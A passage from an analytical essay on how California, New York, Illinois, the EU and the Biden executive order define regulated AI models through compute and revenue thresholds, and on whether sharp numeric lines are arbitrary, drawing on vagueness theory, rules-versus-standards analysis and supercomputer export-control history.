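But a developer's status can change from year to year. A developer with revenues of $400 million in 2026, $600 million in 2027 and $450 million in 2028 would be large in 2028 but not in 2027 or 2029, even if it sold the same model throughout. It could also become large as soon as a bigger company bought it, because the new parent's revenues would count.

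Revenue is also an imperfect proxy for resources. When SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definition, it describes the target as "well-resourced frontier developers". A company that had raised $5 billion from investors but had no revenue would be well resourced by most people's standards, yet it wouldn't count as large under the definition.

New York originally used a compute-based test to identify large developers. The March 2026 amendment replaced it with the revenue test, which narrowed the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The change could leave out a start-up that spends heavily on training before it has customers.

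The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still uses the phrase "a large frontier model" without defining it. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and the bill sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for anyone who operates "a large frontier model" without one. The drafters probably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but a reader could take the phrase to mean an especially large model.

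### Where the model is and what it is for

New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. This condition excludes few popular models, because almost all of them have users in New York. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to people in those states, wherever the developer is based.

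New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. Because the exemption depends on purpose, the law could start to apply to a university that trained a frontier model for research and later sold access to it, even if the model had not changed. At the illustrative chip price used earlier, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so few universities are likely to need the exemption soon.

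Similarly, in all three states, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Sending a model to an outside tester therefore doesn't trigger the duty to publish a report, though sending it to a customer does.

### What counts as general-purpose in the EU?

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a much wider category than California's frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems.

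The definition also mentions training on "a large amount of data", but the words "including where" introduce this as an example of a general-purpose model, not a condition, so nobody needs to decide how much data is large.

The European test depends on what a model can do, while California's depends partly on what its developers were trying to build. A model intended as a general assistant that turned out to be bad at nearly everything could still be "designed for generality of output" in California, but it would have trouble qualifying as competent at a wide range of tasks in Europe. A translation model that unexpectedly turned out to be good at programming and law could meet the European test, but it would be hard to describe as designed for generality under California's.

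The Commission has tried to make the European test easier to apply by adding a number. Its draft guidelines proposed a rebuttable presumption that a model was general-purpose if it reached 10^22 operations and could generate text or images. The final version raised the figure to 10^23 and called the combination "an indicative criterion", according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

The 10^23 criterion is weaker than a presumption. It is evidence that a model is general-purpose, but whether the model is covered still depends on whether it fits the description. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the criterion can be wrong in either direction. A model above 10^23 that only transcribes speech or sharpens images is not general-purpose, while a model below 10^23 can be if it is general and competent enough.

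When the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the training compute threshold and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The Act's duties mostly begin when a provider places a model on the European market. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A recital quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights aren't affected. California, by contrast, has duties that specifically cover the internal use of frontier models.

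### A presumption is not a definition

The stricter European category is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) sets no number for these and defines them relative to other models, as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...".

In a separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations.

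Many legal systems presume that someone missing for seven years is dead. If the person then appears in court, the presumption fails, because "dead" still has its ordinary meaning. If the law had instead defined "dead" as "missing for seven years", the person would still be legally dead after appearing in court.

The EU's 10^25 threshold works like the first kind of rule, and California's 10^26 threshold works like the second. Every model discussed below is assumed to be a foundation model in California and a general-purpose model on the European market.

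| Compute and capability | Frontier model in California? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Above the local threshold, among the best | Yes | Yes |
| Above the local threshold, far behind the best | Yes | Presumed, but the provider can contest it |
| Below the local threshold, among the best | No | Yes, but without the help of a presumption |
| Below the local threshold, far behind the best | No | No, unless the Commission designates it |

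A Californian developer gains nothing by proving that its model is mediocre. In Europe that evidence could matter.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Above 10^25, the Commission can rely on the compute figure, and the provider has to produce evidence to rebut the presumption. Below it, the Commission needs other evidence. This matters most when the evidence is mixed, for example when a model is better than its rivals at mathematics but worse at programming. "Match" is vague here, and further tests may not settle whether the model matches its rivals. The case can still be resolved, because the side with the burden of proof loses when neither side can show that it is right.

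It is not entirely clear what the provider has to prove. Article 51 presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, so the provider would naturally argue that it lacks them. But Recital 111 describes the threshold as leading to a presumption of systemic risk, which goes further. Article 52, which sets out the procedure, lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. EY (2025) describes this as arguing that the model is highly capable but still not a systemic risk.

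Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the guidelines differently, as letting a provider contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities. The difference could decide some cases. For example, the provider of an ordinary chatbot that has fallen behind the best models could easily show this, but might struggle to name a special characteristic that makes the chatbot safe.

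Article 3(64) gives no date for the comparison, but the European Commission, in a Q&A, ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". On that reading, a model can stop having high-impact capabilities because competitors have improved, even though its compute total, and therefore the presumption, has not changed.

A strict reading of "match or exceed" would cover only the few most capable models. The presumption would then be wrong about many models above 10^25, even though, according to the recital, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk. A looser reading would make the presumption right more often, but someone would have to decide how close to the best a model must be.

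The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that this is because developers reserve computing resources well in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will pass 10^25.

### The second European route

The Commission can also designate a model as equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists compute as one criterion, but allows estimates of cost, training time or energy use to indicate it. Others include the size or quality of the training data and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

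One criterion is the model's reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This presumption settles only that criterion, so the Commission still has to consider the others. Business users are easy to count, but the total can change whenever a customer signs up, even if the model stays the same.

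The annex does not say how much weight each criterion carries, and "equivalent" is vague in the same way as "intelligent". Two officials with the same figures could reasonably disagree about whether a model with few parameters, excellent test results and 50,000 business users qualifies.

### A placeholder that outlived its order

Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a "dual-use foundation model" had to perform well at dangerous tasks, be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable in a wide range of contexts. A model that met these criteria counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses.

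The order's interim reporting rule used the 10^26 threshold instead of this description. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

Under the interim rule, a developer wouldn't have had to report a chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if it fitted the description because it could be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The rule would have required a report for a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, although that model didn't fit the description.

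In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order. So a figure that the order used as a temporary screen became part of a permanent definition in three states. The states kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the description of dangerous abilities and the biological threshold. That threshold would have required a report on the hypothetical protein model without anyone deciding whether its data was broad.

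The state definitions might still converge on a federal one. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition adopted in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of the state law.

### The phrases compared

The table treats a number as precise if the law or a settled convention says how to count it.

| Phrase | Law | Precise or vague? | Fixed or dependent on context? |
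|---|---|---|---|
| "broad data set" | Three states | Vague | Depends on what data sets are usual |
| "designed for generality of output" | Three states | Vague | Mostly fixed |
| "wide range of distinctive tasks" | Three states | Vague | Depends on the comparison |
| More than 10^26 operations | Three states | Precise | Fixed |
| Over $500 million in the preceding year | Three states | Precise | Depends on the year and the owner |
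| Academic research exemption | New York | Vague at the edges | Depends on purpose |
| "significant generality" | EU | Vague | Depends on the comparison |
| 10^23 operations, as an indicator | EU guidelines | Precise number, but it doesn't decide | Fixed until the Commission revises it |
| "match or exceed" the most advanced models | EU | Vague | Moves as other models improve |
| More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | EU | Precise number, but open to challenge | Fixed until the Commission amends it |
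| 10,000 registered business users | EU | Precise | Changes with the number of customers |
| "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks | Order 14110 | Vague | Depends on the standard for "high" |

Only one row is both precise and fixed without a qualification.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company with $400 million in revenue trains a general-purpose chatbot with 6 × 10^25 operations and offers it in the EU and throughout the United States.

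Under the three states' laws, the chatbot is a foundation model but not a frontier model, because its total compute is below 10^26 operations. If the company has never trained a frontier model, it isn't a frontier developer and has none of the duties described above. Its revenue doesn't matter yet, because the $500 million test applies only to frontier developers.

Under the EU's AI Act, the chatbot's model almost certainly counts as general-purpose, because it generates language and its total training compute is 600 times the indicative figure for such models. That total is also six times the 10^25 threshold, so the company must notify the Commission, and the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. This classification doesn't depend on revenue. If the model does much worse than the current leaders on standard tests, the company has a serious argument against the presumption,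 though the Commission could ask for evidence about risk as well as capability.

If Executive Order 14110 were still in force, the company would not have to report the model under the interim rule, because 6 × 10^25 is below 10^26. The model might still fit the order's description of a dual-use foundation model if it performed well enough at dangerous tasks.

A 30% error in the estimate wouldn't change any of these results. The company could change them by giving the chatbot another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. That would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make the chatbot a frontier model, so California would require the company to publish a report on it, but not a risk framework. If a corporation with $10 billion in revenue then bought the company, the company would also need the framework and, from 2028, an annual audit in Illinois.

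## Is a sharp line arbitrary, and does that count against it?

A foundation model trained with exactly 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under California law, but a single extra operation would make it one. Nobody thinks that operation makes the model more dangerous, so a natural objection is that the line is arbitrary.

### The paradox of the heap

Ordinary words don't have lines like this, but that leads to an old puzzle. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so if we keep going we should still have a heap when all the sand is gone. The same argument works for training runs, even if we have already agreed on the year and the purpose for which we are calling them large:

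1. A run of 10^26 operations is large.
2. If a run of n operations is large, so is a run of n − 1 operations.
3. Therefore a run of no operations is large.

The conclusion follows if we apply the second line 10^26 times, or fewer times if each step removes more than one operation. An A100 chip running at its rated speed performs 10^20 operations in under four days. Removing that much work from a run of 10^26 hardly seems to matter, but doing so a million times leaves no operations at all. We can also start with a run of no operations, which isn't large, and add one operation at a time to conclude that no run is large.

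Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, says the characteristic mark of a vague term is that it seems possible to argue, step by step, that a tiny change never affects whether the term applies. For "more than 10^26 operations", that argument fails at the first step down, because a run of 10^26 + 1 operations meets the condition and a run of 10^26 doesn't.

### What the statute does to the word

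Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong for ordinary words, and so about what a legislature does when it adds a number.

Kit Fine gave the classic account of supervaluationism in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). On this theory, a vague word has many admissible sharpenings, which are ways of drawing an exact line that respect the clear cases. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

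Suppose the admissible cutoffs for a "large" training run in 2025 range from 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, is then large under every cutoff, while AlexNet is not large under any of them. A run of 10^25 is large under some cutoffs but not others, so "this run is large" is neither true nor false. "This run is either large or not large" is still true, because it holds under every cutoff.

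The second line of the paradox is false because each sharpening has a smallest large run. That run differs from one sharpening to another, so supervaluationists say it is true that some exact number marks the boundary, though no statement naming the number is true. Many people find this hard to accept.

On this theory, a legislature that writes 10^26 into a law picks one admissible sharpening. The choice is arbitrary in that 9 × 10^25 might have done as well, but not every number would have. A cutoff of 10^12 operations, which a modern phone can perform in about a second, wouldn't sharpen "large". If models that everyone agrees are at the frontier fall below a statutory line, the legislature has given "frontier" a new meaning instead of sharpening the old one. And if "frontier" is partly about capability, there may be no admissible cutoff in operations.

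Epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defends in *Vagueness* (1994), is the view that vague words have exact boundaries nobody can know. On this view, the way people use "large" fixes its boundary, but the connection is too complicated for anyone to trace. Even a correct guess at the number would be luck, not knowledge, because if people had used the word very slightly differently, the boundary would have moved but the guess would probably have been the same.

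If Williamson is right, the second premise of the paradox is false at one unknown number. California's legislators almost certainly didn't pick that number when they set their own threshold.

Under either theory, the ordinary word "large" is as vague as before. An engineer who called a training run "large" the day before SB 53 took effect could use the word the same way the day after.

Endicott rejects epistemicism and doubts that we should try to solve the paradox. He points to higher-order vagueness, which means that "borderline case" is itself vague. In the example above, it is hard to see why 10^24 should be an admissible cutoff when 9.9 × 10^23 is not. He suggests that a vague word applies to whatever is sufficiently similar to its clearest examples, and that judging what is "sufficient" often involves judging what matters.

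An epistemicist thinks there is a right answer to whether a protein model's data set is "broad", though a court may be unable to find it. Endicott thinks the law sometimes provides no answer and the judge has to decide anyway.

### Two models with almost the same compute

Two companies could have used the earlier pair of training runs, of 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 operations, to train very similar models. The runs differ in compute by about 2%, which is about five days' growth at the fourfold yearly rate of the largest runs. Yet in California only the company with the larger total has to publish a report and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

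Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds are discrete. Any threshold will therefore separate some models that are nearly alike. This threshold also looks like an accident of writing numbers in base ten. Engineers often work in powers of two, and a legislature that did the same might have chosen 2^86, or about 7.7 × 10^25, which would have covered both models.

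Tax deadlines are arbitrary in the same way. A return filed a minute late is as useful to the tax authority as one filed a minute earlier, and the authority couldn't explain why the deadline isn't a minute later. But it has a good reason to set some deadline, and any other minute would be just as arbitrary.

There are also fairly good reasons for an exact compute threshold. For example, developers can tell before training starts whether the rules will apply. A company could use this knowledge to keep its training compute just below the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this is a limited problem, since using less compute generally makes a model less capable and therefore less risky.

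An exact threshold also helps officials treat companies equally. Under a standard like "high levels of performance", two identical models could be classified differently because different officials assessed them, whereas an exact threshold only allows different classifications if the models differ at least slightly.

An official who has the compute figure can also decide whether the law applies without hiring biologists or security researchers. The official can't exempt a company for supporting the government, or include one for criticising it, without getting the arithmetic visibly wrong. Officials still have some discretion, such as over which companies to investigate.

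A sharp line also gives companies less discretion over whether they are in scope, provided someone else can check the compute figure. Bommasani and colleagues, citing earlier AI policy in New York, warn that a law may fail if each company decides for itself whether it is in scope.

But a number doesn't guarantee any of this. Endicott describes an Ontario regulation that prohibited taking a bullfrog in certain areas unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long. A curved tibia might measure four centimetres against a ruler and six with a tape. Similarly, the 2% gap between the two models is far smaller than the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows.

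### When precision repays its cost

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not drive above 55 miles per hour", from standards, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains the difference by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers work out what a rule allows before people act, while a court works out much of what a standard allows afterwards.

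Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to follow and apply, because each driver and each court has to think the question through again. Kaplow's analysis therefore favours rules for situations that come up often. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r to apply to each case, while a standard costs S to write and s to apply. If rules cost less to apply, the rule is cheaper overall when the number of cases, N, is large enough:

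N > (R − S) / (s − r)

If researching a good compute threshold costs $5 million more than drafting a standard, and each decision then costs $500,000 less, the threshold pays for itself after ten cases. (These figures are only illustrative.)

Few developers train models with more than 10^26 operations, but every developer needs to know whether the law applies to it. A threshold therefore settles many cases, because developers far below it can quickly tell that they are exempt. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece in Transformer, argues that testing every new model directly would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, at a cost many start-ups couldn't afford. The piece probably overstates how much a threshold saves, since officials applying a standard could dismiss most small models at a glance.

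Another difficulty is that the state legislatures seem to have kept the research cost R low by reusing the figure from President Biden's order. How well a rule fits its purpose depends largely on research, and reusing a figure adds none. If training methods change quickly, a legislature will also have to pay for research more than once to keep the rule fitting its purpose.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

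In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer discusses a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. The owner wants to stop animals from annoying the customers. Dogs often do that, so the rule mostly serves its purpose, but it is over-inclusive because it also excludes a quiet, well-trained dog. It is under-inclusive because it does nothing about other sources of annoyance, such as a customer who shouts.

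Schauer argues that we can't keep a rule and get rid of every such mistake. If the waiter may ignore the sign whenever a dog seems quiet, the sign no longer works as a rule, and customers again depend on the waiter's judgement.

A compute threshold is over-inclusive when it covers a huge but harmless model, and under-inclusive when it misses a small model that could help someone build a weapon. California's legislators accepted both kinds of mistake when they made 10^26 operations part of the definition. The EU's presumption is rebuttable, which reduces over-inclusion but makes the rule's scope somewhat less certain.

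These mistakes differ from the problem of the two models on either side of the line. A dangerous model trained with 10^24 operations is far below the line, so it would still be excluded if "more than 10^26" became "roughly 10^26 or more". Moving the line doesn't solve the problem either because, as Heim and Koessler note, a low threshold may cover too much and a high one too little.

Adding conditions to a threshold can help. Kaplow distinguishes how simple a law is from when it gets its content, because a rule can be complicated and a standard can be simple. The Biden order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which made the rule slightly more complicated but was just as precise as the general threshold. It was aimed at one kind of dangerous model that a single number could miss.

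### What vague terms are good for

If sharp lines lead to these mistakes, lawmakers might prefer to leave some terms vague. People often see vagueness as a threat to the rule of law, the ideal that governments should act under laws people can know and follow. Endicott's *Vagueness in Law* (2000) argues that judges can't always treat like cases alike because law is vague.

Endicott argues that settling disputes the law leaves open is an important duty of judges in its own right, and he doesn't conclude that the rule of law is hopeless. The rule of law is also opposed to arbitrary government, and a precise rule can be arbitrary too if it doesn't fit the reasons for having the law. For example, a law that banned leaving a child alone for more than 45 minutes would punish some careful parents and miss some negligent ones. A ban on "neglect" is vague, but it directs parents and courts to what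 matters.

SB 53 uses a similar term in its list of safety incidents, which includes certain deceptive behaviour by a model that "materially" increases catastrophic risk. Replacing that word with a number would probably make the duty worse.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen argues that people who praise vague laws usually have generality in mind. A term is general if it covers many different things, and it can be general without being vague. For example, "more than 10^26 operations" covers chatbots, protein models and systems nobody has invented yet, without borderline cases.

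Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, defends vagueness against Sorensen. He opens with the US Supreme Court's phrase "with all deliberate speed" in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the litigation over racially segregated schools. He thinks the court presumably chose the phrase because it was vague. It let local courts adapt the timing to local conditions, which a merely general term wouldn't have done. But it also let hostile officials delay for years, so a vague duty works much better when the people applying it share its purpose.

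### The dispute over SB 1047

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California Governor Newsom asks whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation at all, or on "the system's actual risks". He says little about whether 10^26 was the right number.

He argued that the bill had both of the faults Schauer describes. In his view, it was under-inclusive because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and focusing on the biggest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". He thought it was over-inclusive because it would have applied strict standards to a large system even when it was doing something basic. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

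Heim and Koessler defend the compute threshold as a first filter. Crossing it leads to notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results then determine most of the safeguards. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and examine the site thoroughly only if it does.

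They also think most AI rules shouldn't mention compute. A biased hiring tool is a problem at any size, so a law about hiring should deal with it. This answers part of Newsom's complaint, because a compute-based law doesn't have to be the only protection. He wrote in the same message that he had just signed more than a dozen bills about specific, known risks.

The defence that a threshold is only a first filter works better against over-inclusion than against under-inclusion. If a harmless model crosses the line, testing can show this and the developer can drop the extra precautions. But a dangerous model below the line never reaches that testing. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to catch some of these models. The EU can also designate models below its threshold, but someone must first notice them.

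After the veto, Newsom asked for the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. They recommend choosing a measure that matches the law's aim. For example, a law about misuse could rely on tests of dangerous abilities, and one about disruption to society could rely on a model's effects once it is in use. But they also consider when a measure becomes available, how hard it is to obtain and whether outsiders can check it. It is unclear which tests can be trusted, and the developer of an openly released model may not know how people use it.

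The report concludes that training compute shouldn't be used alone, and that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. This is much closer to Heim and Koessler's position than the veto message suggests, although the report is more doubtful about compute than they are.

A test that measured risk more directly would still need a cutoff. American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. A toy with 101 parts per million is hardly more poisonous than one with 99, so the limit is as arbitrary as the 10^26 threshold in that sense. But lead is what harms the child, so a lead limit results in fewer serious mistakes than a compute threshold. Newsom's criticism is therefore about the choice of measure. Replacing compute with a test of hacking ability might address it, but would still leave a sharp line.

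### A report, an audit or a ban

How much a line's arbitrariness matters depends on the duties that apply to a model above it. Heim and Koessler propose that cruder measures should trigger duties that cost less and are easier to reverse, and that stricter duties should generally have higher thresholds.

The arbitrariness objection is weak when crossing the line only means having to file a report. At the chip price used earlier, the model that used 1.01 × 10^26 operations cost about $142 million to train. If the report took $200,000 of staff time, the company would be paying about 0.14% more than its rival just below the line. That is slightly unfair, but a vague test could easily cost both companies more in legal advice. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than requiring an unnecessary report, because the report may be how the government learns that the model exists. This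 is a reason to set a reporting threshold fairly low.

An audit is more expensive and may interrupt the company's work, so covering harmless models becomes a bigger problem. If it cost $2 million, the difference between the two companies would be 1.4% of the training cost. But an audit also produces evidence, which a law could use to shorten or cancel later audits. Otherwise, the company would keep paying for audits because of a number that nobody thinks measures risk.

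A ban on training above 10^26 operations would be much harder to defend, mainly because it would block harmless models far above the line. A company that wanted to use 5 × 10^26 operations on such a model would lose the whole project, and no later test could show that the model was harmless because it would never exist. The company planning 1.01 × 10^26 operations would lose very little, since with enough notice it could cut its run by 2%.

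Uncertainty about the compute count would also matter more under a ban. A company whose actual count could be 30% above its estimate would have to aim for about 7.7 × 10^25 to be sure of staying within the limit. Clear notice would matter more too, since nobody should have to risk a $140 million project on the meaning of "large". So a ban needs a precise condition more than a reporting duty does, but it also needs a much better measure than compute. Heim and Koessler allow that compute might determine safeguards directly if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies. That limits how many companies a mistake could affect, but it doesn't make the mistake less likely.

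SB 1047 would have done more than require audits but less than ban models, and people disagreed about how strict it was. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* reports that the bill would have required safety protocols subject to external audits. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have needed the ability to shut down models they controlled, and that the state attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

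A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 compute threshold. He had criticised compute as a basis for SB 1047's safeguards, but he accepted it in a law that mainly requires developers to publish frameworks and file reports, with no required outside audit or shutdown ability. The lighter duties may not fully explain why he signed it, since the politics had also changed.

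## Does a fixed number remove context dependence?

A fixed number removes context from the decision about whether the law covers a particular model. Choosing the number still depends on context, and the number may stop serving its purpose over time.

The old limit on territorial waters worked the same way. Many countries long claimed the sea up to three nautical miles from their coasts, a distance that people often trace to the range of an eighteenth-century cannon. A navigator checking whether a ship was inside the limit would get the same answer for the same position in 1790 and in 1940. But by 1940 the largest coastal guns could fire more than twenty miles, so the limit had little to do with how far a country could shoot from its shore.

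| | Three nautical miles | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the number | Is this ship within three miles of the coast? | Did this model take more than 10^26 operations to train? |
| Choosing the number | Why three miles? | Why 10^26? |
| Serving the purpose | Does the limit still match the reach of guns on the shore? | Are the models above the line still the ones the law is about? |

Whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train doesn't depend on who asks or when, as long as the counting rules stay the same. If a regulator revises those rules, the law can specify which version applies to existing models so that they aren't reclassified.

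### A number chosen for its moment

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. According to Maldonado, no AI model on the market had exceeded it by then, and the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. If she is right, the threshold covered no released models for almost 16 months.

An empty category can still have a clear definition. "Over 150 years old" describes no living person, but anyone can apply it using a birth certificate. A list of released models couldn't have defined the category in October 2023, because the list would have been empty. The threshold could also matter before a model crossed it, since the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule under the order would have required developers to report planned training as well as training under way.

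The order's drafters may have deliberately set the threshold above the compute of every existing model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that some proposals called for a threshold above every deployed system, at 10^26 or 10^27, and the order used 10^26. The article estimates that this was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. The drafters may also have had other reasons, such as the convenience of a round number, but a threshold chosen to exceed every existing model depends on which models existed in 2023.

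Suppose drafters in other years had also multiplied the compute of the largest training run by five. The table applies this rule to the four runs from earlier, on the assumption that each was the largest of its time.

| Year | Largest run | Threshold at five times that run |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 2.5 × 10^18 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 10^26 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

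All four thresholds would be equally easy to apply. The reasoning behind them is the same, but the highest is a billion times the lowest.

The choice of number depends on what a government wants the threshold to do, as well as on the date. European negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, less than two months after the American order. They could look at nearly the same models as the order's drafters, but they chose a number ten times lower because they had a different aim. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the European threshold as covering existing models such as GPT-4, while the American one targeted future systems that might be more dangerous.

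California then copied the 10^26 threshold into SB 53 in September 2025, after Grok 3 and Grok 4 had exceeded it. In 2023, a model above this threshold would have used more training compute than any model on the market, but by 2025 it was closer to being one of the largest.

### Dollars and operations

The $500 million revenue test in the three state laws is also a fixed number, but its meaning changes over time in a different way, because the dollar loses value. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million in 2036 would buy only what $372 million buys in 2026, so a company could become "large" just because prices had risen.

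Lawmakers can correct for this with an index. American merger law, for example, set a notification threshold of $50 million in 2000 and told the government to adjust it each year in line with gross national product. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. (That index follows the growth of the economy as well as prices.)

An operation doesn't lose value in this way. Multiplying two numbers is the same step in 2012 and in 2036, so the unit needs no correction as long as the counting rule is stable. But a dollar pays for more operations every year, and better training methods reduce the number needed for a given ability. A model trained with 10^26 operations therefore tends to be cheaper to make and more capable than one trained with the same number years earlier.

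Falling chip prices also have opposite effects on the two kinds of threshold. At the illustrative price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If the price per operation halved, the run would cost $70 million. A law like SB 1047, which required a cost above $100 million as well as more than 10^26 operations, would no longer cover a run of that size. A law with only an operations threshold would still cover it, and more developers could afford a run that large.

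It would be hard to index a compute threshold the way sums of money are indexed to prices. A price index follows the cost of a basket of ordinary goods, and people broadly agree about what belongs in it. For training compute, someone would first have to decide which change to correct for, and that depends on what the law is for. Suppose that in 2028 a run of 10^26 operations costs a tenth of what it did in 2023 and produces a model that is twice as good at programming but no better at biology. An index based on cost would raise the threshold, one based on programming ability would lower it, and one based on biology would leave it unchanged.

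### Does it matter that the law says "frontier"?

Someone could object that none of this matters, because only the number has legal consequences. SB 53 defines "frontier model," so readers should use that definition instead of the ordinary meaning. If the legislature had written "Category F model" instead, the law would cover the same models. Names also often stay in use after they stop being accurate, as with New College, Oxford, which is more than 600 years old.

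American courts mostly read definitions this way. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a California state senator wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, which the government had classified as "political propaganda" under a law on foreign agents. He argued that the label would damage his reputation. The Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because it defined the phrase neutrally enough to include accurate and honest material.

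Similarly, if SB 53 stays as it is, a developer in 2035 couldn't avoid it by arguing that its model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations was too outdated to count as "frontier".

But a term's ordinary meaning can still affect a case when its legal definition is unclear. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman spread irritating chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, and prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon. The statute's definition seemed broad enough to include what she did. The Supreme Court held that the statute didn't cover her conduct, in part because nobody would ordinarily describe it as using a chemical weapon.

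A court deciding whether the protein model discussed earlier was a foundation model might consider that the legislature called the whole category "frontier". That kind of argument could affect how the court interprets "a broad data set", but not how it interprets the figure 10^26.

Maldonado argues nearly the opposite, that the law should identify the models at today's technological frontier, not everything that crosses "yesterday's compute threshold". If dozens of companies could train a model above 10^26, calling theirs frontier models would mislead most people, even if the statute defined the term. Justice Harry Blackmun similarly thought, in his dissent in *Keene*, that the public would understand "propaganda" in its usual sense, whatever the statute said. Congress replaced the term with "informational materials" in 1995.

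California could fix the false impression just as easily by renaming the category, but Maldonado would still object that the law covered the wrong models. Her main complaint is therefore about purpose rather than the word.

The view that only application matters doesn't answer that complaint, because it explains why a company must obey the number but not why the legislature should keep it. California reviews each year whether to keep the number, and the definition can't settle that question.

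### The limits on supercomputers

The fullest historical test of a fixed computing threshold comes from American controls on exporting fast computers. The word "supercomputer" has the same problem as "frontier". GAO's *Information Technology* (1998), a report by auditors working for the US Congress, explains that the word has no standard definition and that a machine that counted as a supercomputer in 1993 might not count in 1998. The report instead used a published ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers from the year the government acquired each machine.

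Export officials worried that other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, simulate tests or manage a battlefield, so they required companies to get a licence to export any machine faster than a fixed limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes the measure they used, composite theoretical performance, which was a calculated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

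The table shows the limits and the reasons that officials gave or government documents report. The limits from 1996 on are those for countries such as Russia and China. Until August 2000, military buyers faced a lower limit than civilian buyers.

| Date announced or in force | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | The Commerce Department's definition of a high-performance computer |
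| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New technology and a wider range of uses |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS (military), 7,000 (civilian) | A study expected machines up to 7,000 MTOPS to be uncontrollable by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS (military), 12,300 (civilian) | Rapid advances in computers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian) | Chips due on the mass market within six months |
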